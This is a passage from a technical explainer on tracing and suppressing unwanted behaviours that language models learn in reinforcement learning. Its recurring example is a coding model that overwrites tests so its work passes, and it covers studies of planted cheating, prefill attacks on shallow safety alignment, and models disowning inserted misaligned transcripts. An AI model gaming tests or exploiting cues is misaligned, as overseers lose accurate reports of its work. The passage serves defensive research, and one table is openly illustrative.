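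In a second test, Nautiyal computed a separate gradient for every episode. The training logs contained no text, so he sampled new responses from the checkpoint at step 100 and tested whether each method ranked responses with "QZXBT" above those without it in the same group. By then 82% to 93% of responses contained the word. A response without it was unusual for the policy, so the average log-probability per token, a simple measure of fluency, predicted which responses had the word at least as well as any gradient method.

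After a correction for fluency, the results depended on the seed. Each figure below is the probability that a measure ranks a response containing the word higher than one without it, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

| Seed | Gradient direction | Gradient size | Gradient direction, another sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.486 | 0.726 | 0.446 |
| 1 | 0.624 | 0.524 | 0.526 |
| 2 | 0.629 | 0.737 | not tested |

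Gradient direction worked on two seeds, and gradient size worked on a different pair. On seed 1, direction clearly succeeded with one set of responses but did no better than chance with another set from the same checkpoint. A confidence interval computed from one set of responses doesn't account for variation between sets or between training runs. Before the experiment, Nautiyal had required direction to beat both chance and gradient size, with a reasonably narrow interval, but no seed met that standard.

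On all three seeds, the gradient of the "QZXBT" tokens alone had a cosine similarity of 0.11 to 0.30 with a target built from the same word in the model's real responses. The similarity was close to zero or negative when the target placed the word artificially at the start of a reply. This is a good reason to build targets from text the policy has written. It is weaker evidence that attribution can find a cause, since both gradients come from the same word in similar surroundings, so some similarity is expected. In a whole response, the gradients of the other tokens mask this similarity, much as a long episode dilutes a penalty.

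A closely matched earlier experiment, in which the bonus lasted throughout training, suggests that the bonus episodes strengthened the behaviour. When Nautiyal retrained without the episodes that had earned the bonus, the share of 20 test prompts that produced "QZXBT" fell by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points on the three seeds. Retraining without an equal number of randomly chosen other episodes did not change this share on any seed. This *leave-out retraining* is the most direct evidence in the study, though the smallest fall amounts to three prompts. On seed 0, the behaviour still appeared on about 65% of prompts after the removal, probably because the supervised examples had already taught it. The random episodes were matched only in number. Bonus episodes tend to have larger gradients, so a stricter comparison would remove other episodes with gradients of similar size.

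It is unclear how far these results generalise, because they cover one small model and one planted word, and the episode-level test used only one checkpoint per run and one family of methods. A text search for "QZXBT" would also have found nearly all the responsible episodes. Attribution would be worth running for a behaviour whose cause doesn't resemble it, such as sycophancy learned from rewards for friendliness, but the experiment didn't test this. Still, there is no good reason yet to trust a method on harder cases if it fails the controls on one this easy.

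### Why a useful filter need not have found the cause

Attribution has worked better for choosing training data. Hu and colleagues dropped records with negative influence on the expected reward and needed 20% to 67% fewer rounds to match ordinary PPO on standard control tasks. Dropping records at random made training worse. RINSE, the filter built on RL-IF, trains for up to five rounds, scores all the samples, then returns to the start and trains again without the most harmful ones. It needed 43% fewer samples than PPO on average. When Liu and colleagues used it to make GPT-Neo 2.7B less toxic, training was more than three times as fast as usual.

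In *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026) apply the idea to reasoning. Their method, I-PPO, compares each episode's gradient with the average gradient of a set of good worked solutions. It drops episodes whose gradients point the other way and gives more weight to those whose gradients agree most. On five models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, it beat the alternatives by a statistically significant margin in 36 of 45 settings. The smallest model's accuracy on GSM8K was 46.1% with I-PPO, compared with 40.3% with PPO. Among episodes with correct answers, flawed or nonsensical reasoning was more common in those I-PPO dropped, but it also appeared in some that I-PPO kept.

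These gains are real, but they don't show that a filter can identify the episodes that caused a particular change. To improve training, a filter only has to be slightly better than chance on average. Suppose 100 of 10,000 episodes taught the coding model to overwrite tests, and a filter drops 1,000 episodes, including 20 of those 100. That is twice as many as chance would give, and training may well improve. But 80 of the responsible episodes remain in the data, and 98% of the dropped episodes had nothing to do with overwriting.

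A filter can also improve training for reasons unrelated to any particular behaviour. It may remove episodes with badly estimated advantages, as in the navigation game, or reduce noise. I-PPO uses worked solutions that ordinary PPO doesn't use during reinforcement learning, so some of its improvement over PPO may come from them.

Filtering can weaken the training signal against a penalised behaviour. If a penalised episode shares most of its text with honest solutions, its gradient may oppose theirs, and I-PPO would then drop the episode along with its penalty. Before using such a filter, the trainer should count how many penalised episodes it removes.

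### How OpenAI traced a fondness for goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is the one detailed account from a production system, and the investigation it describes did not use gradients. The company's models had come to mention goblins and gremlins increasingly often. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. Investigators later noticed that the optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins.

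They then compared reinforcement learning responses to the same task with and without the creature words. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the responses with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets they examined. To explain why goblins also appeared without the Nerdy prompt, they tracked mentions over training in both conditions and found that the two rates rose by almost the same proportion. They also found many creature words in the supervised fine-tuning data, some of which came from earlier models. A behaviour that began with one reward could therefore spread through training on model-generated text.

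This traces the behaviour to a reward, which is often more useful than a list of episodes because the trainer can change the reward. The comparison within tasks is strong evidence that the reward favoured mentions of creatures. The evidence that the habit spread from the Nerdy condition to the rest is more circumstantial, since two rates can rise together for other reasons. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had begun training before the investigators found the cause. The account also doesn't include a retrained model that differs only in that reward.

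### From a shortlist to a retraining test

For the coding model, a trainer can combine the two approaches, starting with the one that needs less compute. This works only if the run saved every episode's token IDs, advantage and reward components, along with regular checkpoints.

1. **Compare rewards within groups.** For each part of the reward, check whether overwriting responses scored higher than other responses to the same problem. List the overwriting episodes that had positive advantages. If these already explain the behaviour, gradient scores may add little.
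2. **Build the target from real responses.** Use the overwriting spans of a few hundred episodes that the policy wrote, in their original context. Check that the gradient covers the weights that matter. An early version of BehaviorTrace stored only the first 65,536 weights, which did not include those for the planted word.
3. **Score each episode separately.** Use the checkpoint nearest to the episode's own update and include Adam's scaling. Score the span as well as the whole episode.
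4. **Run the controls.** Rank the same episodes by gradient size and by average log-probability. Repeat the scoring with fresh target responses and, if possible, on a second training run. If a control does as well as the attribution scores, or the list changes completely, the scores have not identified a cause.
5. **Remove the episodes and retrain.** Go back to a checkpoint from before the first shortlisted episode and continue training in three branches. One is unchanged, one leaves out the shortlist, and one leaves out an equal number of other episodes from the same steps, with similar lengths, gradient sizes and advantages.

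The last step is harder than in supervised learning because the branches soon generate different episodes, and most shortlisted episodes never recur. One solution is to replay the recorded batches without the shortlisted episodes, which extends the replay of a single update to a longer stretch of training. Everything else stays the same, but the recorded episodes match the changed policy less and less well. The other solution is to sample new episodes and remove those that match a rule, such as "overwriting episodes with a positive advantage before step 200". This includes the effect on later sampling, and it tests a kind of episode rather than particular ones.

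Removing episodes one at a time is rarely worthwhile. Liu and colleagues found that the effect of a single record is usually too small to distinguish from the randomness of retraining. Garima and colleagues point out that deleting one of several near-copies may change nothing even when the copies together have a large effect, so similar episodes should be removed together.

Each branch needs several runs. In BehaviorTrace, three runs with identical settings ended with the behaviour appearing on 100%, 40% and 70% of the test prompts, a standard deviation of 30 points. With that much variation and three independent runs per branch, the difference between two branches would have a standard error of about 24 points, far too large to detect a fall in overwriting from 20% to 10%. Starting all the branches from the same checkpoint should reduce the variation, but the trainer has to measure the reduction.

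If overwriting becomes less common only in the branch without the shortlisted episodes, those episodes helped to sustain it. If it falls equally in both branches that lost episodes, the smaller amount of training is the more likely cause. If it falls in neither, similar episodes may have sustained it instead, or the model may have learned to overwrite tests before reinforcement learning began. The trainer can check the latter by measuring how often the starting model overwrites tests.

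## When the behaviour becomes too rare to be penalised

When the coding model overwrites the tests in 20% of its responses, 97% of groups of 16 responses contain an example to penalise. At a rate of 0.1%, only about one group in 63 does. A penalty that works therefore lowers the rate more slowly as the behaviour becomes rarer, and the curve can look like that of a blocked update. The remaining rate may still matter. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans et al., 2025) points out that even a one-in-a-million failure is a large risk for a model that answers billions of queries.

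### How fast a penalised behaviour declines

Suppose a single logit $z$ sets the probability $p$ of overwriting, and the penalty is the only difference in reward. The average reward is $-cp$, and the slope of $p$ with respect to $z$ is $p(1-p)$. A gradient step therefore changes $z$ by $-\eta c\,p(1-p)$, which changes $p$ by $p(1-p)$ times as much:

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-\eta\,c\,p^2(1-p)^2,$$

where $t$ counts updates. One factor of $p$ is there because the trainer penalises only the responses that overwrite the tests. The other comes from the softmax, since the same fall in a logit removes less probability when less is left. For small $p$ the solution is close to

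$$p(t)=\frac{p_0}{1+\eta c\,p_0 t},$$

so the rate eventually falls as $1/t$, and each halving takes about twice as many updates as the one before. If the logit fell by the same amount at every update, the decline would be exponential.

Convergence is slow even without sampling noise. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) proved in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* that with exact gradients the shortfall in reward shrinks as $1/t$, and that no faster rate is possible, apart from constant factors. An entropy bonus makes convergence exponential, but the resulting policy still gives every action some probability.

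Dividing rewards by their standard deviation speeds up the decline. In a very large group the deviation is $c\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-\eta\,[p(1-p)]^{3/2},$$

and a small $p$ falls as $1/t^2$. The gain comes from the advantage of a penalised episode, which Mroueh's formula puts at $-\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$. At a rate of 0.1% this is −31.6, but groups of 16 cap it at −3.87. Once most groups contain no example, the average change in $z$ is about $-3.87\,\eta p$, and the decline returns to $1/t$.

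*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) derives the same three rates for models that lose points for wrong answers and may abstain. It places the change at a rate of about $1/G$, or 6% for groups of 16.

The next table gives the number of updates needed to bring overwriting down from 20%, with $\eta=0.1$ and $c=1$.

| Rate reached | No division | Division, very large groups | Division, groups of 16 |
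|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,020 | 170 | 300 |
| 0.1% | 10,060 | 600 | 2,650 |
| 0.01% | 100,110 | 1,970 | 25,900 |

Adam's scaling changes these figures, but in an ordinary run the task reward largely determines that scaling, so the penalty's share of each step still shrinks.

Rarity also limits what a larger penalty can do. Che and colleagues show that when a group contains a single example of the rare behaviour, its advantage depends only on whether its reward is above or below the others. Suppose the model can't solve a problem, the detector catches 30% of overwriting, and $c=20$. The average reward for overwriting is $3-0.3\times20=-3$, below the 0 for an honest failure. But a lone overwriting response has an advantage of −3.87 if the detector catches it and +3.87 if it doesn't, which averages +1.55. On average, the update therefore reinforces overwriting, and raising $c$ further doesn't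 change this.

### Groups with nothing to penalise

The chance that a group of $G$ contains both kinds of episode is

$$1-(1-p)^G-p^G.$$

| Rate of overwriting | Groups of 16 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 97% | nearly 100% |
| 5% | 56% | 96% |
| 1% | 15% | 47% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 6.2% |
| 0.01% | 0.16% | 0.64% |

These figures assume that overwriting occurs at the same rate on every problem. If it is concentrated on a few problems, the trainer should compute the chance for each problem separately. Sampling those few problems more often is the simplest way to get more examples of overwriting.

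When penalties are the only difference in reward, resampling until every group is mixed makes the behaviour's rate fall exponentially with the number of updates. But Che and colleagues show that the rate falls no faster per sampled response than it does without resampling, because filling the batch takes extra responses.

The few examples that remain also give a noisy signal. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) considers rewards that are zero except on an event of probability $\varepsilon$. In any direction, the average gradient is then at most $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ times its root-mean-square size. If the penalised behaviour occurs in 0.1% of responses, this ratio is at most 0.032 for the penalty's contribution to the gradient, so the trainer must average over at least 1,000 responses before the signal is as large as the noise.

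Penalised actions can become very rare during agent training. *PGPO* (2026) penalised actions that the environment could not execute. In ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, these actions made up 0.33% of all actions over the whole run and 0.04% in the last 30 steps. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the figures were 1.69% and 0.13%. An agent takes many actions per episode, so a group of episodes can still include a penalised one. At 0.04% per action, a group of 16 episodes with 30 actions each would contain at least one 17% of the time.

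Groups that contain no overwriting still change its probability. In *F-GRPO*, Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026) study groups that have mixed rewards but miss a rare correct solution. Such groups are most common at intermediate sizes, because small groups often have equal rewards and very large ones include the rare solution. Plyusov and colleagues show that the correct solutions a group misses can lose probability even while the total probability of correct solutions rises.

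The probability of a bad response that isn't sampled can move in either direction. Suppose the model solves a problem 20% of the time, fails honestly almost 80% of the time and overwrites the tests in 0.1% of responses. With $c=4$, overwriting earns −1. If each outcome has its own logit, an exact gradient step with unstandardised rewards lowers the overwriting logit by only $0.0016\,\eta$. Honest failures also earn less than average and are far more common, so they lose much more probability, and some of it goes to overwriting. This raises the log-probability of overwriting by $0.286\,\eta$, about 180 times as much as the penalty lowers it. This upward drift reverses once the model solves more than half of its attempts. In a real network the outcomes share weights, so the trainer has to measure the direction of the drift.

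### When almost every episode shows the behaviour

The equation for $dp/dt$ is symmetrical, so a penalty reduces the behaviour as slowly at 99.9% as at 0.1%. At either rate, only 1.6% of groups of 16 contain both penalised and honest responses. But from 99.9% the decline speeds up as honest responses become more common, so the curve shows a long plateau and then a drop.

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) saw a similar plateau in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, where they rewarded models only for producing a particular film quotation. Qwen2-7B, which started at about 3.5%, learned it after a 40-step plateau. Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% and never learned it. The models differ in size as well as starting rate, but Clay and colleagues also used fine-tuning to lower the starting probability, and those models also failed to learn the quotation. Giving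 partial credit for near matches can avoid this problem.

For the coding model, the equivalent obstacle is a lack of honest attempts that can be rewarded. *RLVP* (2026) warns that a penalty alone can leave an agent doing nothing useful, because inaction also avoids the penalty. Its method starts with demonstrations of compliant behaviour, then rewards compliance as well as penalising violations. Fine-tuning the coding model on a few honest solutions before reinforcement learning would serve the same purpose as those demonstrations.

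### Telling rarity from a blocked update

The trainer can sort the log of re-scored episodes by whether each batch contained overwriting. If rarity is the problem, the log-probability of held-out overwriting texts falls after batches that contain the behaviour and stays flat or drifts after the others. If something blocks the penalty, the log-probability falls no further after batches that contain the behaviour than after the others.

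Suppose 0.1% of responses contain overwriting and each batch has 256 responses. About 226 of 1,000 batches then contain overwriting. If the log-probability of the held-out texts falls by 0.020 nats in each of those updates and drifts up by 0.005 nats in each of the others, the penalty lowers it by 4.52 nats over 1,000 updates and drift raises it by 3.87, so the net drop is only 0.65 nats.

In real logs, the effect of a penalty is harder to isolate because Adam's momentum spreads the effect of each gradient over later steps. At this rate, 92% of stretches of ten updates include a batch with overwriting, so few updates are free of a recent penalty. Batches with overwriting also tend to come from different problems than batches without it.

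A replay removes both difficulties. The trainer takes a batch with one overwriting response and runs the update twice, once unchanged and once with that response's gradient set to zero, keeping the other responses' advantages the same. Momentum and the other episodes are identical in both runs, so the difference between the runs is the effect of the penalty. About a tenth of that effect appears in the first step. If the unchanged run lowers the probability of overwriting more than the other run does, the trainer needs more examples. If the two runs agree to within the noise, more examples won't help until the trainer has found the fault in the sign, mask, weight or clipping.

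### Sampling the behaviour on purpose

A steady supply of examples changes the rate of decline. Suppose every update lowers the log-probability of overwriting responses, drawn in proportion to the policy's own probabilities, with a fixed weight $\alpha$. Then

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-\eta\,\alpha\,p(1-p)^2.$$

Dividing the penalty by $p$ removes one factor of $p$ from the rate of decline, which makes the decline exponential. With $\eta\alpha=0.1$, going from 1% to 0.1% takes about 23 updates, compared with about 9,050 under the ordinary penalty.

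Zhao and colleagues' method, RePULSe, gets its examples from a second language model, which learns to generate low-reward outputs that the policy is still fairly likely to produce. The second model keeps training alongside the policy because the policy's likely bad outputs change during training. Each update combines REINFORCE on the policy's samples with a term that lowers the probability of reweighted samples from the second model.

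They first tested it in a setting where they could calculate the exact probability of a bad output. DistilGPT2, a small model, completed the prompt "This man is a" with at most two tokens, and a toxicity classifier supplied the reward. An output was bad if it contained any token from a fixed list, mostly swear words. They added the probability that the first token was on the list to the probability that only the second was, which they summed over the roughly 50,000 other first tokens.

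REINFORCE and PPO lowered this total quickly at first but little after that. RePULSe kept lowering it throughout and ended much lower, with nearly the same average reward. By then the policy had settled on phrases such as "member member", so the experiment provides little evidence about useful text. It does isolate the stall, because it used no KL anchor and counting error did not affect the result.

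The larger experiments used 20,000 ordinary and adversarial prompts, with replies of up to 20 tokens from SmolLM-135M-Instruct and up to 100 from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. An output counted as bad if it scored below a fixed reward threshold. On held-out prompts, RePULSe gave a better trade-off between average return and the rate of bad outputs, mainly where that rate was already low. It also appeared to make automated attacks less successful, though that test used only ten prompts.

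RePULSe needs two sets of samples at each step, which roughly doubles the compute. Zhao and colleagues gave every method the same number of samples, so RePULSe made half as many policy updates. Making fewer updates did little harm because the baselines had nearly converged. With weaker KL penalties, the baselines had not converged, and RePULSe performed far worse after two passes through the prompts than they did after four. The second model also learns little if the policy rarely misbehaves to begin with, and a capable version of that model would be dangerous if it leaked.

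*Qwen-Scope* (2026), from the Qwen team, generates examples of a rare behaviour, endless repetition, without a second model. Sparse autoencoders break a model's internal activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The team used them to find features that grew stronger as text repeated. Amplifying those features made normal responses repeat.

During reinforcement learning, the team generated one response in each group with these features amplified and the rest normally. They compared this with ordinary DAPO on three models, both without dynamic sampling. With amplification, the share of endlessly repeating responses on about 10,000 held-out prompts dropped sharply early in training and kept falling to a very low level for all three models. Ordinary DAPO reduced it only modestly. The effect on other abilities, measured by instruction following (IFEval) and multilingual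 school mathematics (MGSM), was mixed.

| Model | Test | Before RL | Ordinary RL | With steered examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | IFEval | 42.3 | 40.1 | 40.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | IFEval | 71.0 | 70.4 | 69.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | IFEval | 72.0 | 72.3 | 71.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | MGSM | 46.8 | 46.5 | 52.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | MGSM | 70.1 | 71.0 | 72.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | MGSM | 76.6 | 77.6 | 82.4 |

The same features are active when a model repeats text for a good reason, such as copying out answer choices, so the team did not simply suppress them. Penalising steered repetition might also discourage some legitimate repetition, which could explain part of the drop on IFEval, but the differences are small.

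The team first tried steering towards better answers, but this could not produce correct multi-step reasoning and risked teaching the policy unnatural text. Unnatural text matters less in an example the policy should avoid.

### What inserted examples do to the update

An inserted example comes from a sampler $q$ instead of the policy $\pi$. Kim and Barke (2026) analyse the consequences in *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning*, mostly for methods that add successful responses. Without a correction, the gradient pursues a different reward,

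$$R'(y)=\frac{q(y)}{\pi(y)}\,R(y).$$

The sampler therefore determines which forms of the behaviour the trainer penalises. In the earlier importance sampling example, the sampler edits the test file 5,000 times as often as the policy does and replaces the test runner a ninth as often. Without a correction, the same factors scale the two penalties, so the model may stop editing the file but keep replacing the runner.

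Uncorrected examples also weaken the KL anchor. If the sampler produces every rewarded response ten times as often as the policy does, the effective $\beta$ is a tenth of its setting. In one of Kim and Barke's simulations of this effect, the intended objective peaked at around step 70 and then fell, while the distorted objective kept rising.

Multiplying each example by $\pi(y)/q(y)$ restores the intended gradient on average, but also the slow decline, because a response that the policy almost never writes gets almost no weight. Corrected sampling can make the penalty less noisy, but it makes the update noisy if $q$ rarely produces some form of overwriting. The faster decline comes from omitting the correction, which changes the objective. Omitting it is therefore reasonable for a behaviour that should never occur, provided the sampler covers all its forms.

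Clipping can cancel the inserted penalty. If the sampler gives an overwriting token a probability of 0.5 and the policy gives it 0.001, the importance ratio is 0.002, far below the lower clipping limit, and the token contributes no gradient. Taking the ratio's denominator from the policy instead of the sampler avoids this, but the ratio then no longer corrects for the difference between the two.

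Very unlikely examples also add noise. *Delightful Policy Gradient under Distributed Friction* (2026) shows that failures the policy would almost never produce can dominate a batch, because their gradients do not shrink with their probability. Its remedy gives rare failures less weight and keeps rare successes. For a trainer who wants to remove a rare behaviour, that would also weaken the penalty. Examples that are fairly likely under the current policy are safer, and penalising them is less likely to shift probability towards another way of overwriting.

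Inserted examples also need ordinary responses beside them. Zhao and colleagues tried comparing the bad outputs only with one another, and the policy learned to write the least bad of them. In *Qwen-Scope* the ordinary responses in each group provide the comparison. But a steered response then gets a strong negative advantage in almost every group, even after the policy has stopped misbehaving. The trainer should track the behaviour's rate in unsteered samples and reduce the number of inserted examples once it is low enough. (Forcing the first tokens of the behaviour is another way to obtain examples, but it trains the policy only on what follows them.)

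## Whether the penalty lowers only the start of the behaviour

When fresh samples rarely contain overwriting, the penalty may have lowered only the probability that the model takes the first step. If something else supplies that step, the model may finish overwriting the tests as readily as before. The trainer can check this by measuring the probability of the first step separately from the probability of the remaining steps once the first has been taken.

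### Onset and continuation

The *onset* is the first few tokens that begin the behaviour, and the *continuation* is the rest of it once those tokens are present. For a saved behaviour span $b$ that follows the text $s$, with an onset of $k$ tokens, the log-probability splits exactly:

$$\log\pi_\theta(b\mid s)=\log\pi_\theta(b_{\le k}\mid s)+\log\pi_\theta(b_{>k}\mid s,\,b_{\le k}).$$

One pass of ordinary exact-text scoring gives both terms. Rates split the same way, since the behaviour's overall rate is the onset rate times the share of onsets that lead to the full behaviour.

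Suppose the coding model opens the test file for writing in 20% of its responses and overwrites the tests in 90% of those, for an overall rate of 18%. Training then lowers the first rate to 0.2% and leaves the second at 90%, so the overall rate falls a hundredfold, to 0.18%. A sample of 300 responses now has a 58% chance of containing no overwriting, even though the model is still as likely to overwrite the tests once it has opened the file.

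Another model might reach the same 0.18% with an onset rate of 2% and a continuation rate of 9%. The two models look identical in ordinary samples. But if further training raises the onset rate back to 20% in both, the first model overwrites the tests in 18% of its responses and the second in 1.8%.

### The forced-beginning test

To measure the continuation directly, the trainer starts the model partway through the behaviour:

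1. Take about 300 penalised episodes that the starting policy wrote, on many different problems, with the start of each behaviour span marked.
2. Give the model each episode up to the span, plus the first $k$ tokens of the span.
3. Sample the rest with the training settings, and count how often the sampled part completes the behaviour.
4. Do this for several values of $k$, with the checkpoints from before and after training, and plot both rates against $k$.

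The figures below are invented to show the shapes to look for.

| Forced tokens, $k$ | Before training | After, only onset suppressed | After, continuation suppressed too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 70% | 30% | 3% |
| 5 | 90% | 86% | 8% |
| 10 | 94% | 92% | 12% |

The rate at $k=0$ can exceed the ordinary rate, because the text before the span comes from episodes that did overwrite the tests. The largest $k$ has to stop before the saved command replaces the file. Otherwise, every response counts as a hit whatever the model does next.

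The test needs few samples. With 300 continuations, a rate near 90% has a standard error of 1.7 percentage points, whereas measuring an overall rate of 0.18% to within a tenth of its value takes about 55,000 ordinary responses.

The result can be too low if the model reacts to text it did not write. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, had models continue transcripts of seriously misaligned actions and then asked whether the earlier turns were their own. Claude Opus 4.5 disowned them in 88% of cases. It is unclear how much of this was recognition, because there were no misaligned transcripts written by the model itself for comparison. Harmless either-or questions did allow such a comparison. On these, the same model detected 9% to 35% of the inserted openings that argued against its usual preference, and it never disowned its own text. Models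 also often returned to their usual answer without identifying the opening as foreign.

Beginnings from an earlier checkpoint of the same model should seem less foreign than another model's, provided the formatting is unchanged. Wang and colleagues found that hidden tags inserted into messages by their evaluation software substantially affected the models' answers. The trainer can also compare forced onsets with natural ones. At an onset rate of 0.2%, 10,000 fresh responses contain about 20 natural onsets, which is enough to distinguish a 90% continuation rate from a 30% one.

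### Shallow safety alignment

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared chat models with their pretrained base models on harmful answers to 330 harmful instructions. The KL divergence between the two was much larger at the first few tokens of an answer than at later ones, a pattern they called *shallow safety alignment*. When they forced Llama-2-7B-Chat to begin with the opening tokens of a harmful answer, its rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to 42% with five forced tokens and 57% with forty.

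They also tested the reverse. The pretrained Llama-2-7B, which had no safety training, answered 68.6% of the instructions harmfully. When its response was made to begin with one of five stock refusals, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the refusal. A model can therefore look safe after learning little more than how to open a refusal. Reinforcement learning then teaches it little more, because once the model nearly always opens with a refusal, the trainer rarely samples a harmful opening and so can rarely penalise what follows one.

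Qi and colleagues then fine-tuned the chat model on refusals, half of which came after up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. When the model was forced to start with forty tokens of a harmful answer, this training cut the rate of harmful answers from 57% to 4.5%, and it only slightly reduced the model's general usefulness. So a shallow change results from which texts the training covers, and training on other texts can deepen it.

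### Why the gradient favours the start

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, derives where in a response the training signal falls. Let $H$ be the harm of a full response and $h_t$ its expected harm given the text up to and including token $t$. Then

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[H]=\sum_t\mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\Big[\mathrm{Cov}\big(h_t,\ \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

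A token contributes to the average gradient only if the choice of token changes the expected harm. Once the outcome is settled, the covariance is zero, so later tokens contribute nothing.

In the coding example, whether the model completes the behaviour depends mostly on whether it starts, because it continues 90% of the time once it has started. Suppose one logit sets the onset rate and another sets the continuation rate. The slope of the overall rate is $0.2\times0.8\times0.9=0.144$ with respect to the onset logit and $0.2\times0.9\times0.1=0.018$ with respect to the continuation logit, an eighth as much. If training follows the exact gradient until the onset rate reaches 0.2%, the continuation rate falls only from 90% to 82%.

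Young's conclusion that standard training objectives can't produce deep alignment, however good the optimiser, is too strong for a real network. The theorem covers what each position contributes to the gradient, but all positions share the same weights, so a gradient from the start of a behaviour can also change its continuation. Late tokens also receive a signal if the behaviour's outcome stays undecided until late.

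Lyu, Cai and colleagues give a different reason in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (June 2026). Language models tend to continue whatever a text has begun, which the paper calls *autoregressive consistency*. Formally, for any small $\epsilon$ there is a position after which the model gives every next token of the text a probability above $1-\epsilon$. When one token has nearly all the probability, the probabilities respond only weakly to the logits: the squared norm of the matrix of derivatives is below $2\epsilon$. Late tokens therefore contribute little gradient and stay almost as predictable after the update, so the next update also concentrates on the early tokens.

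Their proof covers supervised fine-tuning and DPO. A policy-gradient penalty has the same limitation, because it too barely changes the probability of near-certain tokens. The measurements fit the theory only loosely. In two Llama models, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions but settled around 0.5, where the bound rules out very little. Code may be a stronger case, because Lyu and colleagues give it as the standard example of predictable text.

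The two explanations apply to different tokens. The exact wording of a comment in the new test file may be hard to predict but irrelevant to whether the model overwrites the tests. A final command that completes the overwriting may matter a great deal but be almost certain by the time the model reaches it.

### When the decision comes later

Training does not always change the first tokens most. In *SHALLOWDEFEND* (October 2026), Ma, Liu and colleagues used GRPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B to resist harmful requests spread over several turns. The models first assess the user's intent, then write a decision to comply or refuse, and then reply. In one version, the reward depends on whether the decision is right and whether a reply is present, but not on what the reply says. The KL divergence between the trained and untrained models was spread over the assessment, peaked near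 the decision and then faded.

The position of that peak is indirect evidence, because Ma and colleagues scored every model on the original model's direct reply, which has no decision line, but marked where the decision falls in the models' own responses. Their interventions are more convincing. Forcing a decision to refuse made even the untrained models reply safely. Forcing a decision to comply made the untrained models much less safe, but the trained models stayed far safer.

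Training had therefore changed the replies as well as the decision. When only the decision is rewarded, Young's formula predicts almost no average gradient from the reply's tokens, so this change probably came through the shared weights. Its depth depended on the model. When a forced refusal was followed by the first $k$ tokens of a harmful reply, the trained Llama's safety declined gradually as $k$ increased. The trained Qwen3 was only marginally safer than the untrained one, and the difference disappeared at larger $k$.

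A coding agent may likewise decide in its reasoning, halfway through an episode, to overwrite the tests. To find where the behaviour starts, the trainer can compute the KL divergence between the old and new checkpoints at each position of the saved episodes in which the agent overwrote the tests. If the divergence peaks in the reasoning, the forced beginnings should start there rather than at the command that overwrites the tests.

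### Training from partly misbehaved beginnings

If ordinary sampling rarely reaches the middle of a behaviour, the trainer can start some responses there. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) began some responses with another model's flawed reasoning and trained only on the tokens after it. This raised safety scores over ordinary DAPO by 12.3% on plainly harmful requests and 21.0% on disguised ones. One of the tests on plainly harmful requests used forced beginnings, but none of the tests on disguised requests did, so the training improved ordinary responses too.

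*Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method, PEARL, to remove a behaviour that a model already has. The researchers first trained two kinds of model to misbehave. One cheats on multiple-choice questions, but only when the prompt contains a planted cue, such as a note that an expert favours a particular wrong option. The other learned to write insecure code and now gives harmful answers to a wide range of unrelated questions.

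To remove the cheating, the GRPO baseline samples four responses to each cued question and gives +1 for the right answer and −1 for the planted one. PEARL also samples four responses to each cued question, plus four from each of two forced beginnings, which it makes by cutting off saved cheating responses at random points. It standardises the rewards separately for each beginning, and the forced tokens get no gradient.

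The exploitation rate in the table is calculated over the questions the model answers correctly without a cue. It is the share of these on which the cue makes the model switch to the planted answer. Accuracy is measured on questions without a cue.

| Model | GPT-OSS-20B, exploitation | GPT-OSS-20B, accuracy | Qwen3-4B, exploitation | Qwen3-4B, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 26.1% | 57.5% | 19.8% | 53.8% |
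| Trained to cheat | 70.3% | 45.5% | 71.9% | 46.8% |
| Then supervised fine-tuning | 5.9% | 57.2% | 3.9% | 47.4% |
| Then GRPO | 6.6% | 56.1% | 74.8% | 25.1% |
| Then brief fine-tuning and GRPO | 7.2% | 56.0% | 1.3% | 40.8% |
| Then PEARL | 2.0% | 58.7% | 1.6% | 49.7% |

On GPT-OSS-20B, both GRPO and PEARL brought exploitation well below the original model's rate. GRPO and PEARL differ by only about five questions per run, because the test has 200 questions and the rate counts only those the model gets right without a cue.

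On Qwen3-4B, plain GRPO failed completely. He et al. attribute this to a lack of contrast within groups, since a group gives no gradient when all four of its responses cheat. After brief fine-tuning on honest solutions, GRPO had some honest responses to reward, and exploitation fell to 1.3%. PEARL gets its contrast from the forced beginnings.

That fits the results but may not fully explain them. Before the repair, the cheating models answered 14.0% of cued questions correctly on GPT-OSS-20B and 9.7% on Qwen3-4B, which seems too small a difference to make one run succeed and the other collapse. The two methods also differ on other wrong answers, which GRPO gives −0.2 and PEARL drops.

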